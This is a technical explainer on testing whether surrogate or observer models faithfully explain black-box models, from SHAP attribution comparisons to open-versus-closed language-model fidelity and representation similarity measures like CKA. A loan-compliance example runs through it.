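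Euclidean distance can favour a useless observer. Suppose the black box's attributions for an applicant are 0.2 and 0.1. An observer that always returns the same number ignores the applicant, so its attributions are zero and its distance is 0.22. Another observer has attributions of 0.5 and 0.25, which are in the right proportions but too large. Its distance is 0.34, so it scores worse than the constant observer. Cosine distance is zero for the second observer and undefined for the constant one. Reporting both distances would make this kind of mistake easier to spot.

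Top-*k* overlap can look good just because *k* is large. Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features in one of their tests. Any two sets of 5 out of 7 share at least 3, so the overlap can't fall below 60%, and two random sets would average 71%. In the loan example, the overlap under independent filling is 0% for *k* = 1 and 100% for *k* = 2. Rank agreement can be zero even when both lists contain the same features. This happens across the top five if an observer moves the black box's most important feature to fifth place and shifts the next four up by one.

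Rank correlation across all the features gives too much weight to the ones that hardly matter. If 3 of 20 features drive a decision, the order of the other 17 may be close to random but still affects the score. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) uses a measure from search-engine research that gives more weight to the top of the list. It adds up the sizes of one model's attributions in the order the other model ranks them, discounting lower positions, and divides by the highest possible total. The result depends on which model serves as the reference. The measure also tends to overstate agreement. With the usual logarithmic discount, the tree in the loan example scores 0.63 against the vendor's model even though it puts the wrong feature first.

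Sign agreement on the top few features is probably the most useful of these measures for the compliance officer, because the officer has to tell applicants which factors counted against them. The officer should calculate it separately for refused applicants, because most applicants in the file were approved.

### Comparing counterfactuals

An analyst can also compare counterfactuals by finding the smallest change to an input that would flip each model's decision and checking whether the two changes are similar. DFKI, the German research centre that hosts the review by Dembinsky and colleagues online, describes this as a test of whether the two models' decision boundaries align and credits the idea to Amparore and colleagues.

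The measure in Amparore and colleagues is actually a little different. It uses a single counterfactual, taken from the observer, and tests it on the black box. They call it prescriptivity because it measures how well an explanation works as advice. If the boundary between two decisions is at an output of 0.5, the method finds the point *x*′ nearest to the original case where the observer's output is exactly 0.5. The score is then

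max(0, 1 − 2 × |*h*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)|)

Prescriptivity equals 1 if the black box's output at *x*′ is also 0.5. In one example, a neural network gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Making the explanation's three feature changes, which included lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduced the score to about 0.49. This gives a prescriptivity of about 0.98.

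That example was chosen because it worked. On a dataset about drug use, explanations worked well as advice for linear and logistic models and, with SHAP, moderately well for random forests. They worked poorly for neural networks, nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines. The observers in these tests were linear models that each explained a single case, so a larger observer might do better.

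In the loan example, the test can catch advice that wouldn't work. The tree's counterfactual is for the applicant to stay in the same job for longer, but changing only that feature doesn't affect the vendor's model. The vendor's model has a different counterfactual, staying at the same address. However, if the analyst allows only counterfactuals that match someone in the file, both models give the same one, a person with neither a recent move nor a recent job change. The test then no longer shows the difference between the models, just as with conditional Shapley values.

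Testing an observer's advice takes only one query per applicant, and the black box needs to return only its decision. Finding the black box's own counterfactuals takes many more queries. Either way, the result depends on how the analyst measures the size of a change, since there is no natural way to compare an extra year in a job with an extra thousand dollars of income. A counterfactual also gives little information about how the models treat applicants far from the decision boundary. If the observer recommends several changes at once, the black box may be responding to only one of them.

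### An observer that matched better but explained worse

ShapGAP's developers tested it on 569 breast tumours with 30 features and 1,000 German credit applicants with 20. The black box was a random forest. The observers were logistic regressions and decision trees of varying depth, all trained on the forest's predictions for existing records. The developers split each dataset into ten parts, tested the observers on each part after training them on the other nine, and averaged the results (ten-fold cross-validation).

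On both datasets, logistic regression matched the forest's decisions better than the trees did but had a much larger ShapGAP. The developers concluded that a tree could explain the forest more faithfully despite its lower output fidelity. If so, choosing an observer by output fidelity alone would have led to logistic regression, the less faithful explanation.

However, the attributions being compared may be in different units. A logistic regression computes log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, and then converts them into a probability. According to SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, the package's attributions for such a model are in log-odds. For random forests and decision trees from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the attributions are in probabilities. The published description of the ShapGAP experiments mentions the package's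 fast methods for trees and for linear models, but doesn't mention converting one scale to the other.

This difference in scale could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose one feature raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 98% in both models. Its attribution is 0.48 on the probability scale but 3.89 in log-odds, so the Euclidean distance between two identical models would be 3.41. A decision tree uses the same scale as the forest and so avoids this penalty, even if it is a poor copy. Cosine distance is less sensitive to the units, but they can still affect it, because converting log-odds to probabilities can also change the proportions between features.

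The package may also have treated missing features differently for different models. For linear models, it compares each feature with its average in the data. For trees without a background dataset, it follows every branch that a missing feature could lead to and weights each branch by the number of training records that went down it. Under this method, a feature that the tree never uses gets no credit, even if it always matches one that the tree does use.

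Even so, the developers' conclusion may be right. The tumour data include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are nearly interchangeable. A logistic regression and a forest can easily rely on such features to different degrees while making the same predictions. But the size of the reported gap isn't good evidence of this unless both sets of attributions were in the same units.

Anyone repeating the experiment could avoid the problem by using the general-purpose method, with the same background data, to explain the probability of the same class for every model. The class matters because the package returns separate attributions for each class of a scikit-learn forest, and picking the wrong one reverses every sign. The direction is easy to get wrong, even in SHAP's own tutorial on film reviews. It states that higher values mean a review is more likely to be negative, but the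 next sentence states that the features shown in red, which have positive values, make a positive review more likely.

### The disagreement problem

Attribution methods often disagree about which inputs a single model relies on. Krishna and colleagues call this the disagreement problem, and 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed said they had often run into it. When an observer model and a black-box model seem to rely on different inputs, the difference might therefore come from the attribution methods.

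One study measured how much explanation methods disagree by applying six of them to a range of models. The six were SHAP's general-purpose method, LIME, which fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs around a single case, and four methods that use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk labels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement across the top 11 words was below 0.1 in most cases.

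The methods agreed more in some settings. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. But when two of the gradient methods scored individual pixels in the photographs, their correlation was 0.001. The methods generally seemed to disagree more with more features and more complex models.

If an analyst used one method to explain the COMPAS network and another to explain an exact copy, the two networks would often appear to reason differently by this standard.

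Two methods can disagree about which inputs matter without either being wrong, because they may define importance differently. Amparore and colleagues explain that LIME rates a feature as important if small changes to it affect the output, while SHAP rates it as important if the output would be different with a background value in its place. If an applicant's income is so high that another thousand dollars makes no difference, LIME would assign little importance to income in explaining the approval. SHAP would assign it a lot, because an applicant with an average income might have been refused.

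Practitioners have no good way to settle these disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, people said they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreed standard for evaluating explanations.

An analyst comparing an observer with a black box can at least keep the choice of method from creating differences between the models' results by using the same attribution method, way of filling in missing features, background data and output scale for both. If the method relies on sampling, the analyst should run it several times on each model, because a difference between the models means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs on the same model.

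### When both sets of attributions are wrong

Using the same method for both models doesn't help if the method makes the same mistake about each. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) describes cases in which a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a higher score than the most influential features. It traces this to the definition of SHAP scores, so better software wouldn't fix it. A developer can also alter a model to make its attributions misleading.

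*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether a feature's SHAP value predicts the effect of artificially changing that feature. It covers 116 features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had identified inside a language model. SHAP values had a modest correlation with the size of the effects, 0.26 for a linear model and 0.28 for a small neural network, but no significant correlation with their direction. The linear model's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. These results may not carry over to loan applications, but they are a reason to test a few of the signs directly before relying on sign agreement between SHAP values.

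It therefore makes sense to repeat the comparison with a second method that works differently. A simple one is to replace one feature at a time, much as analysts do with pieces of text when they study language models. If both methods find that the vendor's model relies on the address and the tree relies on the job, the officer has a good reason to reject the tree's explanation. If the methods disagree, the officer can find the applicants on whom they differ most, make small, realistic changes to those applications, and test them on the vendor's model.

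*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training. If a model was trained this way, two methods may agree about it because of the training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for other models.

Another way to check the whole procedure is to plant a known effect in the data. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) did this with an observer of a complex forecasting system. The researchers added a price feature whose effect they knew and compared that effect with the observer's SHAP values for price. The correlation was 0.961, which is a good result, but the test compares the observer with the planted effect, not with the forecasting system's own attributions. A single planted feature is also fairly easy to recover unless it is closely correlated with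 another feature, as job changes and moves are in the loan file.

The officer could set a harder test by building a stand-in for the vendor's model that uses the address and ignores employment. The officer would then train one observer that uses the address and another that uses employment, and compare each with the stand-in. If the comparison doesn't show that the first observer is the better match, the officer can't trust the same method to test the tree against the vendor's model.

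## Using an open language model to explain a closed one

Anyone can download an open language model and inspect its internals, but many of the most widely used models are closed. Researchers often study an open model and hope that their findings also apply to a closed one. The open model serves as the observer, but it is usually not trained on the closed model's outputs. Any agreement between the two then comes from similar training rather than imitation, so no training loss measures how well they match.

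Suppose the lender now has a closed language model read each applicant's covering letter and answer "true" if the loan should be refused and "false" if not. The compliance officer wants to know which sentences led to a refusal, and has an open model that usually gives the same answers. Chlenski and colleagues tested how far an open model can be trusted to explain a closed one.

### From two probabilities to an attribution

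A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Some providers return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and for a true-or-false question the method needs only two of them. The log-odds are

ℓ = log *P*(true) − log *P*(false)

If the closed model assigns a probability of 90% to "true" and 9% to "false", with the rest going to other tokens, the log-odds ℓ is log 10, or about 2.3. To get a sentence's attribution, the analyst deletes the sentence, reruns the model and subtracts the new log-odds from the old. If deleting the sentence about a recent move changes the probabilities to 60% and 30%, ℓ falls to about 0.7, so the attribution is about 1.6.

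Log-odds also have a simple link to the model's internals. Let *z* be the model's representation at its last layer. The model computes each token's logit by multiplying *z* by a fixed list of weights for that token and adding up the results. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from all of them, and this constant cancels in the log-odds. So ℓ = *z* · *v*, where *v* is the weights for "true" minus the weights for "false". If deleting a sentence changes the representation by Δ*z*, the attribution is

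Δℓ = Δ*z* · *v* = ‖Δ*z*‖ × ‖*v*‖ × cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

The length of *v* is fixed for a given model and task, so the attribution depends on how far the deletion moves the representation and how closely that movement lines up with the direction separating "true" from "false". If ‖*v*‖ is 1, a movement of 10 with a cosine of 0.05 gives an attribution of 0.5, while a movement of 2 with a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8.

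Chlenski and colleagues compare two models on each of these quantities using *r*², the squared correlation. This is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line function of the other's accounts for. Unlike the *R*² used earlier for trained observers, *r*² doesn't penalise values that are consistently too large or too small. It therefore suits models with different scales, such as GPT-4.1, whose log-odds can exceed 30, and Llama 3.1-8B, whose log-odds stay below 10.

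### Agreement on answers, sentences and words

The study covered eleven models from four families. Five were open models that the researchers ran themselves: Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three larger Llama models are also open, but the researchers used them through a provider and treated them as closed. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are closed.

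The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage containing the evidence. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the instructions, the passage and the question, which gave 27,516 deletions for each model.

| Measure | What it compares | Internal access needed | Median *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | log-odds | none | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity | attributions of deleted sentences | none | 0.451 |
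| Mechanistic fidelity: size | ‖Δ*z*‖ | both models | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic fidelity: direction | cos(Δ*z*, *v*) | both models | 0.201 |
| Mechanistic fidelity: attention | average attention to each sentence | both models | 0.904 |
| Cross-level fidelity | one model's attention with the other's attributions | first model only | 0.002 |

The first two medians cover all 55 pairs of models. The three mechanistic medians cover the ten pairs of open models, and the last covers open models paired with every other model. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions.

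The researchers shuffled one model's attributions to measure how much agreement would arise even if the models did not respond to the text in similar ways. They swapped attributions only between sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same pair of answers from the two models. After shuffling, the median *r*² was 0.175. Most of this came from deleting the question, which pushes any model away from its original answer. Among passage sentences alone, *r*² was 0.017 with shuffling and 0.404 without it, so the models do agree to some extent on which evidence matters.

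Closed models can also give different results when run twice, which limits how well anything can match them. Over five repeat runs, GPT-4o's attributions correlated with each other at 0.953 on average, and GPT-4.1's at 0.958. The product of these, 0.913, is the highest *r*² to expect between the two models, and every other pair had a higher ceiling. Random variation therefore explains very little of the gap between 0.451 and 1. Changes to the models over time are a separate problem. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but their correlation with a run from about two months earlier was 0.925.

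Agreement was much lower when the researchers deleted one word at a time, with a median attribution fidelity of 0.168. It fell just as much between open models, which give the same result every time, so random variation can't be the cause. An officer relying on an open model therefore has weaker support for highlighting individual words in a letter than for pointing to a sentence.

The attention results are a reason to be cautious about comparing internals. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model processes the current one, and people often read them as a sign of which tokens are important. The open models had very similar attention patterns, but these patterns were almost useless for predicting attributions, partly because attributions can be negative and attention cannot. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign, average attention accounted for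 20% of the variation in the size of attributions, though some of this merely reflects the large effect of deleting the question.

The high score for size is also partly misleading. Deleting an instruction moves every model's representation a long way, and shuffling among sentences with the same role and position still left an *r*² of 0.681. On passage sentences alone, agreement on size was 0.599, compared with 0.046 after shuffling. For these sentences, the size of the movement inside an open model accounted for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. The size of the movement is therefore the most useful internal signal in the study, though it can't show whether a sentence counted for or against the applicant.

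The researchers repeated the comparison on three other sets of questions and found the same general pattern. Across all seven versions of the test, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. But fidelity varied a lot. On WinoGrande, which asks models to fill a blank with one of two options, median fidelity was only 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions.

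### Why mixing true and false answers inflates agreement

Chlenski and colleagues found that pooling questions whose correct answer is true with questions whose correct answer is false produces much of the difference in these results, where models seem to agree on answers but disagree on the reasons.

Suppose two models' log-odds average 2 on the true questions and −2 on the false ones, with equal numbers of each. Within each group, each model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with the other model's. Over all the questions, the covariance is 4 and each model's variance is 5, so the correlation is 0.8 and *r*² is 0.64. The overall correlation is high only because both models can usually tell true from false.

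This effect influences attributions much less, because whatever puts a question on the "true" side raises the log-odds both before and after a deletion, so it cancels in the subtraction. The researchers therefore recalculated both measures within each group.

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
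| Correct answer true | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer false | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Correct answer true, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Correct answer false, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap between the models' agreement on answers and their agreement on reasons nearly disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses among questions both models get right. The reversal calls for some caution, because keeping only right answers removes all the log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and restricting a variable's range tends to lower its correlations. But the first three rows still undermine the simple claim that models agree on answers more than on reasons.

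For the officer, the correction mostly lowers the prediction score. Attribution fidelity stays between about 0.43 and 0.56, so the open model's attributions still don't explain around half of the variation in the other model's. Pooled prediction fidelity remains a good way to choose between open models, since its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

Agreement between models also depends on the type of change made to the prompt. In a separate test on 400 items, the researchers replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt with ten alternatives and compared how each model's log-odds shifted. The average *r*² between models was 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.840 in this test, but the *r*² between their shifts was only 0.095. Deleting sentences on the same kind of question gave a median of just 0.145, so agreement was low for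 both types of change. Still, an open model that shows which sentence matters may not show how a closed model would react to different instructions.

### When the open model points to the right sentence

An open model can explain a closed one well on some prompts even if it doesn't on average. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such prompts using Qwen 2.5-14B as the observer and GPT-4o as the black box. For each question, they measured how much Qwen's answer weakened when they deleted the passage sentence it depended on most. This measure, which they called Qwen's support, requires no queries to GPT-4o.

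In the third of questions with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the one that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. In that top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words with the question would have done so 63% of the time. Much of the 82% agreement can therefore be achieved without a language model. But pairs of hosted models agreed only about 78% of the time on the same questions, so an observer has little room to do better.

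The result held for all six hosted models, with a match of 76–86% in the top third and 43–53% in the rest. A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence, and Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict a match as support did. The match was slightly lower in Qwen's most confident third than in the others, at 57% compared with 61%.

The method worked mainly when the answer was "true". A true answer often appears in a single sentence of the passage, while a false one may depend on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal. The method also failed when a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, which is when an auditor would need it most. The two models had the same top sentence in only 40–49% of the high-support cases of this kind, compared with 66–80% when both gave the same wrong answer.

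If the closed model returns probabilities, the officer can find the important sentence in one letter without an open model. Deleting each sentence in turn takes one query per sentence, and the result describes the closed model itself. An open model is more useful when the officer has thousands of letters to explain, or wants to study internals that can't be seen in the closed model.

### Cheaper explanations from a proxy

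To save money, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, explained a cheaper model, which they call a proxy, and used the result as an explanation of the expensive one. LIME and SHAP, the attribution methods in their tests, each used 1,000 altered versions of an input to explain one output, so explaining 50 outputs from GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100.

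Their method first tests whether the proxy is good enough for the task. It takes inputs on which both models give the same answer and explains each model directly. It then measures how accurately each explanation predicts the expensive model's answers on altered versions of the input. If the accuracies for input *i* are *q*ᵢ(proxy) and *q*ᵢ(direct), the test calculates

*d*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ(proxy) − 0.9 × *q*ᵢ(direct)

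The proxy passes if a 99% confidence interval for the average of *d* is entirely above zero. The test stops when the result is clear or after 50 inputs, whichever comes first. From then on, the method uses the proxy's explanation when the two models give the same answer and explains the expensive model directly when their answers differ.

Liu and colleagues tried this with twelve models: GPT-4o and its mini version, DeepSeek V3, seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering exam questions and writing short answers. Proxy explanations of GPT-4o reached over 90% of the fidelity of direct ones, at about 11% of the cost. The saving was largest when the proxy ran on the analyst's own computer, though the published cost ratios still work out at about 7% of the direct cost for film reviews and 18% for exam questions. The initial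 test can take up to 50,000 queries to the expensive model, so using a proxy saves money only when there are many more outputs to explain.

Nearly 99% of the proxies that passed the screening met the 90% standard, and the rest came close. With LIME, however, the screening also rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of the proxies that met the standard.

An attribution fidelity of 0.4 or 0.5 is compatible with a proxy fidelity of over 90% because the two scores measure different things. Chlenski and colleagues compare the attributions themselves. Liu and colleagues measure how well an explanation predicts answers, as a percentage of how well a direct explanation predicts them. This percentage can be high even when the explanation contains little information. Suppose 88% of the altered versions of a review keep their original label, and a direct explanation predicts 95% of the labels correctly.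 An explanation that always predicts the original label identifies no important words, but it would be right 88% of the time, which is 93% of the direct explanation's fidelity.

The proxy method also leaves out the hardest cases. It explains only answers that the models share, and it discards proxies that fail the test. The medians for the eleven models, by contrast, include Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which matched every other model poorly. Restricting the inputs probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because keeping just the BoolQ questions that both models answered correctly raised attribution fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.586.

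A practical test shows the proxies' value more clearly because it includes a baseline. Liu and colleagues removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, least important first, for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using direct explanations, 55% using proxy explanations and 46% by deleting at random. The proxies achieved 92% of the direct result, but random deletion achieved 76% of it, so the proxies provided about two-thirds of the improvement that direct explanations made over random deletion.

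That works well for someone who wants shorter prompts, but it is not enough for a refused applicant, who needs the right reason for one particular decision. The officer could use a proxy to find the sentences worth checking, then query the closed model a few times with those sentences deleted from the letter.

### Closed models that return only text

Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they returned no token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its guide to using OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the field for these probabilities as always empty. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that the company's reasoning models had never offered them, starting with o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning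 models don't offer them, but a user there did get some probabilities from GPT-5.1.

The results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may not apply to newer models, and nobody can repeat the measurements in the same way on many of them. Even providers that return probabilities may list only the most likely tokens. When a model is nearly certain of "true", "false" may be missing from the list, which leaves the log-odds undefined. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, this typically excluded about a quarter of the deletions, mostly those where a hosted model was most confident.

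An analyst who sees only a model's text output can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This gives a rough estimate when the answers vary, but if the model outputs "true" 99% of the time, 100 answers will contain about one "false" and the log-odds will be very uncertain. The proxy method avoids this problem for tasks with fixed labels because it needs only the closed model's answers.

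Another option is to return to training an observer on the closed model's outputs. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a network to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. A second network learns from the first to pick out the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence in the response. Once trained, the second network needs no further queries to the closed model.

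Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, not causal. Their observer can therefore confuse facts that nearly always appear together in the letters, as the officer's decision tree did with jobs and addresses. During training, they can also send the closed model prompts with some sentences removed, which should help separate such facts. This takes extra queries. In their experiments, it was optional for standard benchmarks but beneficial for large-scale deployments.

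### Training one model to describe another

The observers described so far produce scores that people must interpret. Some researchers instead train a language model to describe a model's workings in words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can explain itself better than other models can. The researchers kept one copy of the model unchanged as the target and trained a second copy, or a different model, to explain it.

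In their main test, the explainer received a pattern of activity from inside Llama 3.1-8B and had to describe the text that produces it. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the pattern would appear, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On patterns from ordinary web text, a trained copy of Llama 3.1-8B scored 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. Llama 3.1-70B, which is about nine times as large as the 8B model, scored 12.6.

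Part of this advantage comes from sharing an internal format. The other two models needed an extra layer to translate Llama 3.1-8B's activations into their own. When the researchers trained that layer in advance, the 70B model's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8. With this training, the 70B model scored 45.2 on another set of patterns, identified by a sparse autoencoder, which matched the 45.1 that Llama 3.1-8B scored when explaining itself.

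In another test, closer to the officer's problem, the researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

| Explainer | Target: Llama 3.1-8B | Target: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 62.7% |

Each model explained itself better than it explained the other, which Li and colleagues count as evidence of privileged access, a model's advantage in explaining its own workings. But Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, because Llama was such a weak explainer on this task that its advantage on itself didn't make up the difference. The general finding that models explain themselves best therefore has an important exception when the question is which part of the input mattered.

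A later result suggests that an explainer can drift towards describing itself even when its training data describe another model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change if a hint or other cue were removed. The training examples described the model as it was before training. A penalty kept its answers close to the original ones, but some changed anyway.

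Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model usually described the new behaviour. It did so in 79% of these cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its answers changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the new one. Guo and colleagues call the tendency of explanations to follow a model's current behaviour "introspective coupling".

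The researchers then replaced Qwen's training examples with ones that described Llama 3.1-8B. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when every example described Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy about Qwen fell from 88% with its own examples to 69%.

It isn't yet clear when coupling occurs. In an experiment with random errors in the training examples, it appeared when at least 70% of the examples matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60% or below. The Llama examples matched less often than that and still produced coupling, so 70% can't be a general threshold. Guo and colleagues say their account is incomplete, and each of their models learned only one narrow task.

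An open model trained to explain a closed one could give explanations that sound right but describe the open model instead. Testing them on letters that both models treat alike would not reveal this. The officer should choose letters where deleting a sentence changes one model's answer but not the other's, and check which model the explanation fits.

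## Comparing internal representations

Comparing representations requires two neural networks, so suppose the lender has built one and the compliance officer has trained a smaller one to copy it. The officer can run both on the same applications and save the activations of every unit in each layer.

### Why single units don't match

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks that started from different random weights to store the same information in the same position, so comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on is not a reliable way to compare their layers.

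A network can also spread information over several units. Let *a* stand for a recent move and *b* for a recent job change, each 1 for yes and −1 for no. The lender's network might have one unit for *a* and one for *b*, while the officer's network has units for (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees, and the next layer can recover *a* and *b* from it by adding and subtracting. Both networks hold the same information, but no unit in one matches a unit in the other. Pairing units also fails if the lender's layer has 512 units and the officer's has 64.

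*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 similarity measures, some for outputs and some for representations. Many of the representation measures either rotate one representation to fit the other or compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another, so they don't require pairing units between the networks.

### Three common measures

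Let *A* be a table of the black box's activations at one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Let *B* be the same for the observer, with the inputs in the same order. The analyst first subtracts each column's average. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

CKA(*A*, *B*) = ‖*B*ᵀ*A*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ × ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret. For each pair of inputs *i* and *j*, multiply their rows in *A* entry by entry and add up the results to get *K*ᵢⱼ, which is large when the black box represents the two inputs alike. Do the same with *B* to get *L*ᵢⱼ. Then

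CKA(*A*, *B*) = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. It equals 1 when both networks arrange the inputs the same way, apart from overall scale.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, also builds a table of similarities for each network. The analyst chooses how to measure the similarity of two inputs and how to compare the tables. The original version correlated the two inputs' activations, then compared the tables using rank correlation. The analyst can also measure straight-line distances between the inputs' activations and compare the ranks of those distances.

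Procrustes distance fits one representation to the other. It uses the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings *A* closest to *B*, and measures the distance that remains:

min ‖*AQ* − *B*‖ = √(‖*A*‖² + ‖*B*‖² − 2‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖\*)

Here ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A perfect fit gives a distance of zero. The right-hand side also works when the layers have different widths.

The table below compares these measures on four applications, one for each combination of *a* and *b*. The black box's representation is always (*a*, *b*). RSA uses the ranks of straight-line distances.

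| Observer's representation | CKA | RSA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*b*, *a*), reordered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*b* − *a*)/√2), rotated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2*a*, 2*b*), doubled | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| (10*a*, *b*), stretched in one direction | 0.71 | 0.87 | 18 |
| (*a*, 0), *b* missing | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2 |

Reordering the units or rotating a representation doesn't change any of the three measures. Rescaling a whole representation or adding a constant to a unit doesn't change CKA or this version of RSA either, but it can change Procrustes distance unless the analyst centres and rescales both tables first. The original version of RSA can change under rotation, because rotating a representation can change the correlations between inputs.

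Uneven stretching can change all of them. CKA is 0.71 in both of the last two rows, even though the stretched representation still contains both attributes and the representation in the last row has lost *b* completely. The next layer could undo the stretch by dividing by 10.

Other measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, ignore stretching. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument that this is reasonable because a following linear layer could reverse the stretching. They also report the objection that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, such a measure can treat all full-rank representations as equivalent. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) connects the two approaches by proving that when linear CKA is close to 1, a linear map can predict one representation well from the other. The reverse doesn't hold, as the stretched representation shows.

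Stretching can also hide a difference. Let *c* stand for income, independent of *a* and *b* and on the same scale. If the lender's network represents applicants as (10*c*, *a*) and the officer's network as (10*c*, *b*), CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. The networks share only income, but income varies so much more than the other attribute in these representations that it determines almost the whole score. If the lender's network rejects applicants because of *a*, CKA would barely reflect the absence of *a* from the officer's network.

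In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) checked whether several similarity measures could match layers across networks. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. For every layer in one network, the most similar layer in another network of the same design should be the one at the same depth. With CKA, this was true 96% of the time for the convolutional networks but only 35% of the time for the transformers. With Procrustes distance, the rates were 19% and 18%. Random guessing would have been right about 12.5% of the time for the convolutional networks, which had 8 blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which had 12.

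Differences in scale between layers may partly explain why Procrustes distance did poorly. Klabunde and colleagues found that rescaling strongly affected its performance in published tests, and that no measure did best on all of them.

### Identical representations, different reasoning

The officer now writes a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of *a* and *b*, so the two attributes are independent. Just before the output, both networks represent each applicant as (*a*, *b*). The tables *K* and *L* are identical, so CKA and RSA are both 1 and Procrustes distance is 0.

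The lender's network then outputs *a*, and the observer, which is the officer's network, outputs *b*. Changing an applicant's address history reverses only the lender's decision, and changing the job history reverses only the observer's. The two networks therefore reason differently even though their representations are identical. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the information available at a layer, but it can't show which part of that information the rest of the network uses. To find that out, an analyst has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

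On this test set, the officer would notice the problem anyway, because the two networks give different answers for half the applicants. On the lender's file, the networks would always agree, since *a* and *b* are equal for every applicant. CKA would also be 1, so the networks would pass both checks.

The choice of inputs can hide a difference in what the networks represent. If one network represented only *a* and the other only *b*, CKA would be 0 on the test set but 1 on the file.

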